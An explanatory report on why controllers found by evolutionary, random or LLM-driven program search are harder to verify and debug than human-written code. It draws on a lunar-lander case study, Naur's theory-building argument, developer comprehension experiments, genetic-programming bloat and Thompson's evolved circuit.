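# Why control code found by evolutionary or random search is harder to verify and debug than code people write

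## How a search produces a program

Control code is a program that repeatedly reads measurements and determines what a machine, a network or an industrial process does next. A household thermostat, for example, reads the room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and repeats. Its rule can be as short as "below 19.5 degrees, on; above 20.5, off". The glossary entry *Control Loop* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists the parts of a control loop: sensors that measure, a controller that calculates a response from the measurements and set points, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors that carry it out. Because the cycle repeats, the controller can correct for events that nobody scheduled. For the thermostat, the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* mentions opening doors, the weather outside and the number of people in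 the room.

Landing a spacecraft takes a longer rule. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a simulated task researchers use to test control methods, the controller receives eight measurements at every time step: two for position, two for velocity, the craft's tilt, how fast the tilt is changing, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. It then either fires one of three engines (left, right or main) or does nothing.

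An engineer can write a landing controller by working out from the physics when to brake and how hard. A computer can also search for one by generating many candidate programs, running each of them, and keeping whichever scores best. Google has used a scheduling rule found by this kind of search in its data centres. Researchers have also applied the method to networks, as with Remy, a program from MIT that generates rules for how fast computers should send data.

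### One loop, step by step

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for a lunar lander controller, using a set-up small enough to follow from start to finish.

Before anything else, a search needs a fitness function, the automatic score by which it ranks candidates. Guo and colleagues took theirs from the simulator. According to Gymnasium, the score rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground earns 10 points. Every frame of main-engine fire costs 0.3 points and every frame of side-engine fire 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100, and a flight counts as a success at 200 or more. A candidate's fitness is its average over K flights:

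f(π) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ R(sₜ, π(sₜ))

Here π is the candidate program, sₜ the eight measurements at step t of flight k, π(sₜ) the action the program outputs, and R the points for that step. Guo and colleagues used K = 10 flights.

1. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants, writes an initial population of ten candidates, each a short Python function from measurements to action.
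2. The simulator flies each candidate and computes its fitness. A candidate that stops with an error, or returns an action that does not exist, gets the minimum score.
3. The search picks high scorers as parents.
4. The LLM reads the parents' code and writes variations on it. These offspring compete with the existing population for places, and the loop returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, or generations, the search returns the program with the highest score. The longest search, with about 200 calls to the LLM, produced a 59-line function that reached 200 points on 70% of flights. A neural network trained on about the same amount of simulated flying reached 200 points on 60% of flights, but its average score was higher (214 against 144).

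The 59 lines are easy to read. Above a height of 0.6, in the simulator's units, the program fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, and otherwise corrects the tilt. Between 0.6 and 0.2 it brakes at a speed of 0.5 and also corrects sideways drift. Below 0.2 it brakes at a speed of 0.2. It is less clear why the first threshold is 0.6 rather than 0.7. The prompts required the LLM to supply a rationale with its code, but the selection step used only the score, so a candidate with a bad rationale and a good average would still have survived.

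People still choose the simulator, the points and the number of flights in a search like this. *GA-Agent* (2026), which concerns evolutionary search for the settings of industrial-style controllers, lists further choices made outside the loop that critically affect the result: the population size, the number of generations, the range of each setting, and the weights on conflicting objectives. Human judgement therefore goes into the scoring and the limits of the search, and much less of it into the rule itself.

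### How the methods differ

All the common methods propose programs and score them. They differ mostly in where the next candidate comes from.

Genetic programming is the oldest of these methods. Alan Turing wrote about "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, and *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) credits the modern form to John Koza's work around 1992. Koza's version stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the tips. Crossover cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps them. If the parents are (x × y) − (x + 2) and 3 × y, swapping x × y in the first for y in the second gives the children y − (x + 2) and 3 × (x × y). Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, so y − (x + 2) might become y − sin x. The children are always grammatical, so they will run, but the search has to run them to determine whether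 they do anything useful. McDermott and O'Reilly contrast this with inductive programming, a neighbouring field that typically works only with programs known to be correct.

Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021) found in their survey, *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, that users of genetic programming usually describe the behaviour they want with input/output examples. Common selection methods add up a candidate program's errors on all the examples, and the total doesn't show which ones it got right. Lexicase selection, a newer method, keeps that information. It shuffles the examples, keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first one, then keeps only the best of those on the next, and continues until one candidate is left or the examples run out.

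Monte Carlo sampling works on one program at a time instead of a population. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that takes a short piece of machine code and looks for a faster equivalent. STOKE makes a random change and computes the new program's cost, which combines how wrong its outputs are with how slowly it runs. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It sometimes accepts one that raises the cost, because a search that only moves to better programs gets stuck at the first program that no single change can improve. STOKE assigns a program of cost c a probability proportional to exp(−βc), where β is a constant. The chance of accepting a worse program is its probability divided by the current program's, which is exp(−β × the increase in cost). If β is 0.1, STOKE accepts a change that adds 10 to the cost 37% of the time, and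 one that adds 50 less than 1% of the time.

Monte Carlo tree search builds each program from scratch, one statement at a time. In the version that *Improved Tree Search for Automatic Program Synthesis* (2023) describes, a neural network ranks the possible next statements, and the search adds the most promising one at each step until it reaches a solution, an invalid state or the maximum program length. If the attempt fails, the search starts again with a score that discounts states it has already visited. Partial programs that leave memory in the same state share one visit count, so the search does not waste attempts on equivalent programs. AlphaDev, the Google DeepMind system that found faster sorting routines, also used tree search.

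The choice of method can decide whether a search finds anything. *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search* (2018) compared a tree search with Monte Carlo sampling for finding three-line programs. Within 20,000 attempts, the sampler solved no task that allowed four or more kinds of instruction. The tree search solved 40 to 50% of tasks when few kinds of instruction were allowed, and around 9% when it could choose from all 17. Even with a million attempts, the sampler solved none of the tasks that allowed all 17.

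LLM-driven search replaces random cutting and swapping with edits from a model trained on a large amount of code. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. The user writes a scoring function and a skeleton program with one crucial function left to evolve. FunSearch shows the LLM two earlier versions of that function, labelled version 0 (the worse) and version 1 (the better), followed by the opening line of the next version, which the LLM completes. FunSearch discards programs that run too long or give invalid outputs and adds each of the rest to one of several separate populations. It periodically clears the worst half of the populations and restarts them from the best programs in the surviving ones. The published results took on the order of a million LLM samples.

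AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, needs only thousands of samples and evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, compared with FunSearch's 10 or 20. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the LLM usually returns an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the current program and a passage to replace it. The system runs new programs on easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to tests that need more computation. The evaluator is ordinary code, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as a deterministic program that runs a candidate and scores it. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced in 2026 that AlphaEvolve was on general sale to Google's cloud customers.

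In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), LLM agents design and run their own experiments as part of the search. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents write and revise explicit controllers for simulated fluid flow. But the path from the first program to the best one can be short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 LLM-driven runs of 100 iterations each and traced the best program in each run back to the starting program. The median path was six steps on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming tasks. Most of the other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

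### Search is different from translation

A lot of code that nobody typed is produced without search. A compiler turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. A model-based code generator takes a diagram in which an engineer has connected blocks representing the parts of a controller, and produces source code that does what the diagram shows. MathWorks' *Trace Simulink Model Elements in Generated Code* documents how one widely used tool links the two. Comments in the generated code link to the block each passage came from, and an engineer can also select a block and jump to its code. If a line looks wrong, the engineer can inspect its block and perhaps ask a colleague who remembers why it is there.

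When a tool translates a model into code, engineers can also check the tool instead of its output. Taft (2016), in *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator*, explains that a project can skip verifying the generated code if the generator is "qualified", meaning that it has undergone rigorous and expensive verification. NASA's software engineering handbook similarly tells projects to keep the input model and the generation tools under version control. However, Denney and Fischer write in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* that most generators are not qualified, so engineers still have to test and review all the generated code, down to matching textbook formulas against it.

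Qualifying a search tool would achieve much less, because even a bug-free search only returns the highest-scoring candidate it tried. Whether that candidate does the job depends on what the score measures.

STOKE is an awkward case because it uses search to do a compiler's work. One of its results, a multiplication routine used in cryptography, is 16 lines shorter than a standard compiler's output and runs 1.6 times faster. It also uses a different algorithm from the code STOKE started with, so tracing it line by line would be hopeless. But the original program fully specifies what the new one must compute, and Schkufza and colleagues used a validator to prove the two equivalent. A search for a lander controller has no such specification. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did start its search from an existing heuristic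 controller, but the aim was a program that behaved differently and better.

### What it means to check a program

A specification states what a program must do, separately from the program itself. Hu and colleagues put a short one in their instructions to the LLM, defining a safe landing as a touchdown with low vertical speed, the craft upright and barely rotating, and both legs on the ground. A usable specification would need a number for "low". Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the word "specification" for FunSearch's scoring function, which can be confusing because a score ranks candidates against each other, while a specification can reject all of them, including the one with the highest score.

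Verifying a program means establishing that it meets its specification. A proof does this for every input the specification covers, while tests and code review give partial evidence. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the outcome. Proofs are much slower than tests. STOKE's validator completed well under 100 proofs a second, too few to guide a search, so Schkufza and colleagues guided the search with test cases and used the validator only on promising candidates. Debugging means finding the cause of a wrong behaviour and removing it.

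This report examines the claim that control code produced by search is harder to verify and debug than code people write for the same job. People who write about evolved controllers often make a different comparison. Guo and colleagues compare their 59-line controller with a neural network of about 10,000 parameters and conclude that an engineer can inspect and verify the 59 lines far more easily. That seems right, but it doesn't show how the 59 lines would compare with a controller that an engineer had written and could explain. The claim could hold even though much human code is also hard to check.

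Searches also differ in how much human reasoning they preserve. A search that adjusts four numbers in an engineer's formula keeps nearly all of the engineer's reasoning, while genetic programming that starts from random program trees has none to keep. FunSearch falls in between because it evolves one function inside a skeleton written by a person. Many LLM-driven runs may be closer to adjusting numbers. When Pelleriti and colleagues sorted every edit in their 121 runs into nine types, the most common was changing a numerical setting.

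## What the author of a program knows about it

The thermostat rule "below 19.5 degrees, on; above 20.5, off" leaves out most of what its author knows about it. The author knows that the one-degree gap keeps the furnace from switching on and off every few seconds, and that the rule can ignore the weather because the thermometer will soon register the weather's effect on the room. To make the house cooler at night, the author would lower both numbers together. Somebody who had only the rule might lower only the first number, to 17, and the room's temperature would then swing by three and a half degrees.

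In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this kind of knowledge is the main product of programming, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. One of Naur's examples is Newton's mechanics, where a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, but also see how the law applies to a pendulum or a planet and recognise similar situations. Naur held that nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as nobody can write down the criteria for recognising a face or a tune. He concluded that no documentation could fully contain a programmer's theory.

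According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory can do three things that someone with only the documents can't. The programmer can explain how the program relates to the world, including what it leaves out (the weather, for the thermostat). They can say why each part is the way it is (the one-degree gap). They can also change the program well, because they see how a new demand resembles what the program already does.

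Naur's main case is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B got the annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. It then sent group A its proposals for adding the new features. Several major proposals didn't use facilities that the compiler's structure already offered and that the documentation discussed at length. Group B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Group A's members spotted this at once and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made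 it entirely ineffective.

Another of Naur's cases, closer to control code, is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. The producer adapted it to the sensors and displays at each site. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the installations had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finding programmers cleared up easily.

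These are two anecdotes, and Naur doesn't say which of them he saw himself. Group B did produce the compiler it wanted. Losing the theory made later changes worse, and the damage took years to show.

### The argument about search

Naur wrote about teams of people and did not discuss search. Getting from his view to a claim about search-generated code takes four premises:

1. Authors can explain each part of their programs.
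2. The program text does not contain all of that explanation.
3. People draw on the explanation when they check or change a program.
4. A search leaves no such explanation behind.

If all four hold, people who check or change search-generated code lack knowledge they could have used if a person had written it. Each has exceptions, though, and these matter most for old code and LLM-driven search.

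### Authors forget, and leave

In 2018, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers to name a file they had worked on and to rate, without looking, how well they still knew it. The researchers compared the answers with a forgetting curve from nineteenth-century psychology:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of the knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the developer last edited the file, and s is the strength of the memory. For developers who had edited the file on only one day, the median s was 65. At that value, R falls to one half after 45 days and to about 6% after six months.

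Developers forget a file much more slowly if they have worked on it repeatedly. One developer who had edited a file on 11 different days still rated their familiarity with it 8 on a scale from 1 to 9 after 299 days away. Following other people's changes to the file didn't seem to help.

All of these are self-ratings, and there is some reason to distrust them. In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig asked 17 experienced developers to answer questions about their own systems from memory, and the developers rated their knowledge lower as they reflected on their answers. But they thought architecture and the intent of the code were the most important things to remember, and what they thought important was related to what they recalled correctly. This gives Naur some support, since intent is much closer to a theory than the details of a file are.

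Often the author of a program is no longer available. Naur called a program dead once the team that had its theory dissolves, even if the program still runs and does useful work. Engineers who maintain such a controller have nobody to ask why a threshold is 0.6, just as they would have nobody to ask about a controller generated by search.

Some human code may never have had a good explanation. In *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, the software engineering researcher Thomas LaToza reproduces a 2010 collection of 371 questions about code that developers had found hard to answer. In the largest group, of 42 questions, developers asked why somebody had done it this way and not another, and whether it was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". The computer scientist John Regehr has described students who search by hand, tweaking their code until the tests pass.

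The contrast with search is strongest for a program whose author wrote it with care, still works on it and can answer questions. An abandoned program still keeps some of its author's theory, as the compiler's structure was still visible after ten years. A maintainer who finds an odd line in such a program can reasonably assume that somebody had a reason for it, and try to find that reason. If a random mutation introduced the line, the only explanation may be that the program containing it scored well.

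### How much a reader can recover

A skilled reader can learn a surprising amount about a program from its code alone. In an example from LaToza, two less experienced developers read a function for 10 and 12 minutes and then described it step by step. An experienced developer concluded after a minute that it was "just updating a cache".

Control code has a further advantage, because the reader can often check it against the physics. If a lander falls at speed v and its engine can slow it at a rate a, it needs a height of v²/2a to stop. An engineer can compare that height with the thresholds in Guo and colleagues' 59-line controller and work out whether they leave enough room. The engineer doesn't need to know how anybody arrived at the thresholds, because the justification has to be true of the program but doesn't have to be the one its author had in mind.

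Naur was more pessimistic. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from its documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. But he also warned that trying to rebuild the theory is costly and may produce a different one, which suggests that people can build some theory from a text. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, agrees with Naur that the theory is the core output of the work, but thinks the advice to start again goes too far, at least for large programs.

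A search-generated program could be harder to understand than an abandoned human one, because there may be no single coherent account of it. How much harder depends on the search. A program that an LLM wrote in the style of human code is probably easier to understand than a program tree grown from random branches.

### Whether people need the theory to find mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026). The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with an LLM chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining task. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the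 remaining task, for example by changing a plus to a minus or negating a condition. The participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

| Program | Planted errors found | Share of markings that were wrong | Seconds per error found (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 |
| Written with an LLM | 80% | 3.4% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 |

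The differences in speed are statistically significant, although the one between the first two rows only just is (p = 0.043).

It is less clear that the participants were using a theory. They said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the code they had produced with the LLM. Remembering the original helps only if somebody has changed the code since, because a mistake the author made will match what the author remembers.

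The unseen programs are the closest match for search-generated code, since an engineer who receives a program from a search hasn't seen it before either. But the same is true of a program from a colleague, so the experiment shows that code you know is easier to check, but not that code from a search is harder to check than other people's code.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something slightly different: what developers learn about a tool while writing code that depends on it. They randomly divided 52 developers into two groups of 26. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with it. One group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete solutions on request. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio without AI, covering concepts, reading code and debugging.

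The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is 15% of the total, although the paper gives 17%. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme included the work, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

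How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal, though the groups were too small to be sure. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand a task over, but he objects to the finding on speed because half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code. Without them, the AI users were 25% faster. He also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model. The people who retyped the code scored as low as those who pasted it in, so typing out a program evidently does very little to give a person its theory.

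Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested 54 computer science students on their own programs. The students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe, randomly assigned to use either a coding agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. They then answered up to 12 questions about their code without seeing all of it, such as what a passage was for or what would happen if it changed. The students with the agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it before did slightly better, but the advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each program's first version.

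In all three experiments, people at least read the task and worked on a program themselves. A search can go through thousands of candidate programs that nobody reads. An engineer who then reads the program it selects may know how candidates were scored, having designed the scoring, but otherwise probably starts out knowing less about it than these participants knew about their programs.

Some teams manage without this understanding. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accept working code from AI agents before they can explain it. One team gave a bug to an AI to analyse and fix, then ran regression tests, which check that the program still does what it did before. The tests are then the only check on the program, and with search-generated code they may be the same tests that selected it.

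### What LLVM asks of contributors

Open-source projects such as LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, have had to decide how much a contributor must understand. LLVM's current policy lets contributors use any tools, but they must read and review everything an LLM generated before asking anyone else to. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable. Contributors should also "be able to answer questions about their work during review", which is close to Ryle's definition of having a theory.

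LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions "that they can fully understand", but it does not require complete understanding from every contributor. It strongly recommends that contributors write their own description of each change, covering the motivation, the approach, the expected impact and any open questions. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval.

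According to the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code*, changes should be small enough for the author and the reviewer to understand every part, and contributors must themselves write the code that Rust's safety guarantees depend on. Jynn Nelson (2026), who wrote Rust's policy, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that polished work no longer indicates effort and understanding.

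These rules are only weak evidence that understanding prevents bugs, because LLVM's stated reason for them is to protect reviewers' time. In its policy, LLVM also calls a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning, "a strong signal of value and correctness". Such a proof doesn't depend on what the contributor knows, so it would be just as good if a search had found the optimisation.

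### Whether a recorded reason explains anything

The older search methods leave no explanation of the programs they find. A complete log of a genetic programming run records which branches the search swapped and what each child program scored, but it contains no reasons because there were none to record.

LLM-driven searches can record reasons, such as the rationales that Guo and colleagues required in their prompts. A reader may have only a few to read, since the best programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' runs were typically only four to six steps from the start.

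However, the LLM writes its reason before the program runs, so the reason is a prediction. Suppose the LLM raises the height at which a lander begins its final braking from 0.2 to 0.25, and writes that this gives the craft more time to slow down. The average score rises by 10 and the search keeps the change. The craft may now be landing more slowly, or it may be landing at the same speed but on both legs instead of one, which is also worth 10 points. The new height may also just happen to suit the test flights. The log would look the same in all of these cases.

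People also write down reasons that turn out to be wrong, but a reviewer can question them about those reasons. The theory Naur describes is largely the ability to answer such questions. Goedecke thinks that AI agents have some of this ability too. In their logs, agents form a hypothesis about how a system works, test it and revise it, and he refuses to believe that anything could debug a million-line codebase without doing so. He leaves open whether agents can do this for very unusual programs. He thinks the bigger problem is that they can't retain a theory and have to build it from scratch every time somebody starts them.

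How much of this applies to search depends on what the LLM can do. FunSearch's LLM only completed the next version of a function, so it could not test ideas about earlier versions. The agents in *AgenticEvolve* can run experiments, and their logs could contain something much closer to what Goedecke describes.

An engineer can also ask an LLM to explain the program. The LLM has to reconstruct an explanation as any other reader would, though it may well be correct. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of how practitioners describe losing their understanding of software, reports one practitioner's concern that a plausible AI explanation does not necessarily give people a lasting understanding. Balepur and colleagues' results fit this concern. Students who used their coding agent understood their programs less well than the chatbot's users did, even though the agent summarised its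 work and let them review each edit.

A recorded reason is more useful once somebody has tested it. The lander's reason was about slowing down, so an engineer could fly the program a few hundred times with each threshold, from new starting conditions, and compare the touchdown speeds. Testing all six steps on the path would take about six experiments. The engineer has to run them because a search that ranks candidates only by their total score won't.

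## Reading the code and finding the fault

When a lander crashes, the engineer knows that the controller as a whole did something wrong. To find the fault, the engineer has to compare what each part of the program should have done on that flight with what it did, and look for the part where the two differ.

Hu and colleagues print both the lander controller their search started from and the best one it found, so a reader can try this on both. The two programs have the same structure. Each works out a target angle and height, compares them with the craft's actual angle and height, and picks an engine to fire. Comments in the starting controller explain what its parts are for. The craft should tilt towards the pad, but a tilt of more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) "is bad". The target height should be proportional to the distance from the pad. Once a leg touches the ground, the program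 replaces its height calculation with a rule that only slows the fall, because "that's all we need after contact". If somebody had typed 4.0 instead of 0.4, or got a sign wrong so that the craft tilted away from the pad, a reader could find the mistake by comparing the line with its comment.

The search changed nearly all the numbers. It raised the limit on the target angle to 0.6 radians and gave the target height a new formula:

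target height = 0.3 × |x| + 0.7 × v²

Here x is the horizontal distance from the pad and v is the vertical speed. In the code the search found, the height calculation also keeps running after a leg touches the ground. As a result, a craft standing still at height zero fires its main engine if it is more than about 0.26 from the centre of the pad. The starting controller would leave it standing there.

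An engineer can't easily tell whether this is a fault. The engine might lift a badly placed craft and let it move closer to the pad, or it might waste fuel and tip over a craft that had landed safely. In the starting controller, the hop would clearly be a bug because it would contradict the comment. The new comment mentions only reducing the vertical speed, so the LLM probably didn't plan the hop, but the search would have kept an unplanned hop that raised the score. An engineer can measure whether hopping helps, but not what the line was supposed to do.

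When nobody has stated what the code should do, a reader can sometimes work it out from physics. The v² in the new formula makes sense for a falling craft, since the height it needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. But v² is also positive when the craft is climbing. Directly above the pad at a height of 0.2, an upright craft climbing at a speed of 1 fires its main engine and climbs even faster, where the starting controller would leave the engines off. This is a fault regardless of what anyone intended, but a lander probably never climbs that fast so close to the ground in a normal flight, so the fault would not have shown up in the score.

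Code from older kinds of search gives a reader even fewer clues to its purpose. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve programs that find a number in a list. They point out that a reader can usually determine the purpose of a fairly complex expression in human code, while an expression in an evolved program may have no definable purpose. Remy's developers likewise described working out what its dozens of rules are for as a hard reverse-engineering job.

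### Methods that need no stated purpose

Some debugging methods need only a way to check whether a run failed. One of them, delta debugging, automatically shrinks the failing input. Suppose a lander crashes on a flight that starts with a sideways drift, a tilt and a spin, and later meets a gust of wind. The tool reruns the flight without the gust. If the lander still crashes, the tool leaves the gust out; otherwise, it puts the gust back. After doing the same with the tilt, the spin and the drift, the tool might be left with a flight in which the drift alone causes a crash.

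For control code, the tool has to shrink the starting conditions and disturbances rather than a recording of the measurements, because each measurement depends on what the controller did before it. Otherwise the method works the same way on any program, including one found by search. It narrows down the conditions under which the program fails, but the engineer still has to find the lines responsible.

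The engineer can also remove or freeze parts of the program and see what changes. If removing a rule prevents the crash, the rule contributed to it, but other flights may still depend on that rule. If removing a rule changes nothing, the rule may be useless, it may duplicate another rule that takes over when it is gone, or it may handle a situation that the tests don't include.

### Why evolved programs contain so much idle code

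A large part of a program produced by genetic programming is often useless or redundant, a problem known as bloat. Wolfson and colleagues measured programs in nodes, the operations and values that make up a program tree. In two examples, they simplified correct programs by hand, cutting one from 50 nodes to 14 (72%) and the other from 58 to 26 (55%). Smaller pieces of their programs show the same redundancy. One 23-node fragment does the same thing as a 7-node fragment from another program. The longer fragment tests whether one number is greater than another, then repeats the test in the "no" branch, so the code for a "yes" to the second test can never run.

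The simplest reason for bloat is that idle code doesn't lower a program's score if the score ignores length. Wolfson and colleagues chose not to penalize length, partly because other researchers had reported that such penalties do harm. Crossover also copies fragments into places where they have no function. Wolfson and colleagues suggest that this explains some sensible-looking code that can never run, since it may have been useful in the program it came from.

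Idle code can also protect a program's descendants. Suppose 36 of a program's 50 nodes do nothing. A mutation that changes one node at random will leave the program's behaviour unchanged at least 72% of the time. In a program with only the 14 working nodes, nearly every mutation would change the behaviour, and most changes to a good program make it worse. The longer program therefore has more offspring that perform as well as it does, even though its own score is no higher.

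Penalising length does not always hurt the search. Wolfson and colleagues cite Kinnear, who evolved sorting programs and found that a length penalty made them shorter and made the search more likely to find a program that worked in general.

### Simplifying programs and mining them for patterns

A tool can remove some idle code automatically. Wolfson and colleagues built one that replaces a test of whether something equals itself with "true", and replaces "if true, do X, otherwise do Y" with X. It applies rules like these throughout the program without changing what the program does. No tool can decide in every case whether two pieces of code are equivalent, so any simplifier must miss some idle code. After simplification, the programs still had between 17 and 175 nodes, and the larger ones remained hard even to follow.

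The researchers then tried to find the important parts by comparing many successful programs. They had run their search on sorted lists 50 times, and 35 of the runs had produced a program that made no errors on lists of up to 5,000 numbers. They reasoned that if independent runs keep arriving at similar fragments, those fragments probably do something useful. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect and clean up the 35 programs.
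2. Compare every fragment with every other, and give each pair a distance between 0 (equivalent) and 1 (no sign of similarity). The distance reflects how much editing would turn one fragment into the other, with edits that barely affect behaviour costing little.
3. Group fragments that are all within 0.3 of each other, taking at most one from each program, and have a person work out what each group does.

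The groups they describe contain fragments from six or seven of the 35 programs. In one group, the fragments lower the top of the search range when the target is smaller than the middle number. This is a standard step in binary search, which halves the range each time.

Another group of fragments handled ranges of just two positions, though at first they seemed to have no purpose. Each fragment did nothing if the program was already at the right position, and otherwise moved it to the middle of the range. The middle of a two-position range rounds down to the lower position, so a program that only looked in the middle would never check the upper one. The evolved programs avoided this by jumping to the upper position first, then using the fragment to move to the lower one unless the number was already found. A maintainer who deleted this code as useless would have introduced a bug.

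The method has limits as a debugging tool. Two of the fragments in that second group were in code that could never run, so a fragment can be common even if its program doesn't use it. The method also needs many independent successful runs, which took about two days each on average. Most importantly, the researchers could recognise the steps of binary search because they already knew it, and nobody would have that advantage with a controller whose strategy is new.

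### Thompson's circuit

An extreme example of a search result that people could not explain is the electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, which is a chip with a grid of small logic cells. A computer sets what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours by writing to the chip's memory. The search controlled a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

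The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one, or any components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long.

Thompson started with 50 random configurations and tested every candidate on the real chip. Each received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score depended on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best of the original 50 put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the whole search of 5,000 generations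 took two to three weeks.

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced all the wiring that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did as well as before, the program left the cell fixed and went on to another. In one corner of the grid, fixing any single cell did too little damage for the test to detect, but fixing all of them did noticeable damage, so Thompson had to check these cells himself by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

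The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Thompson thought the small number might not be a coincidence, since mutations in idle cells do no harm. But some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. The output of one cell's logic was not connected to anything, yet the circuit failed badly when Thompson held that output at a constant value. He suggested that such cells might be influencing their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

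The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance there. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that it was exposed to during the search, but made occasional errors outside that range.

Researchers who later analysed the circuit explained much of this. When the input goes high, the circuit stops changing within about 20 nanoseconds and stays inactive until the input goes low again. Within 200 nanoseconds of that, the output settles on the right value for the length of the pulse. Small differences in how one part of the circuit restarts determine the result, and the rest of the circuit turns them into a steady output. This depends on precise signal delays between the parts. The mysterious cells lie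 on or next to the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

The researchers never found out how an inactive circuit retains the length of the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. Their best guess was that stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges. The search's history helped only partly, because the first circuit in the run that responded to the tone's frequency had the same logic diagram as its predecessor, which did not respond.

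Even so, the researchers could conclude from their analysis that the circuit was very unlikely to start misbehaving suddenly after working for a long time, because every high pulse forces it into a fixed, stable state. A circuit with feedback loops might otherwise fail this way, and a short test would not reveal the problem. Engineers can sometimes establish that a design has a property they need without understanding all of it.

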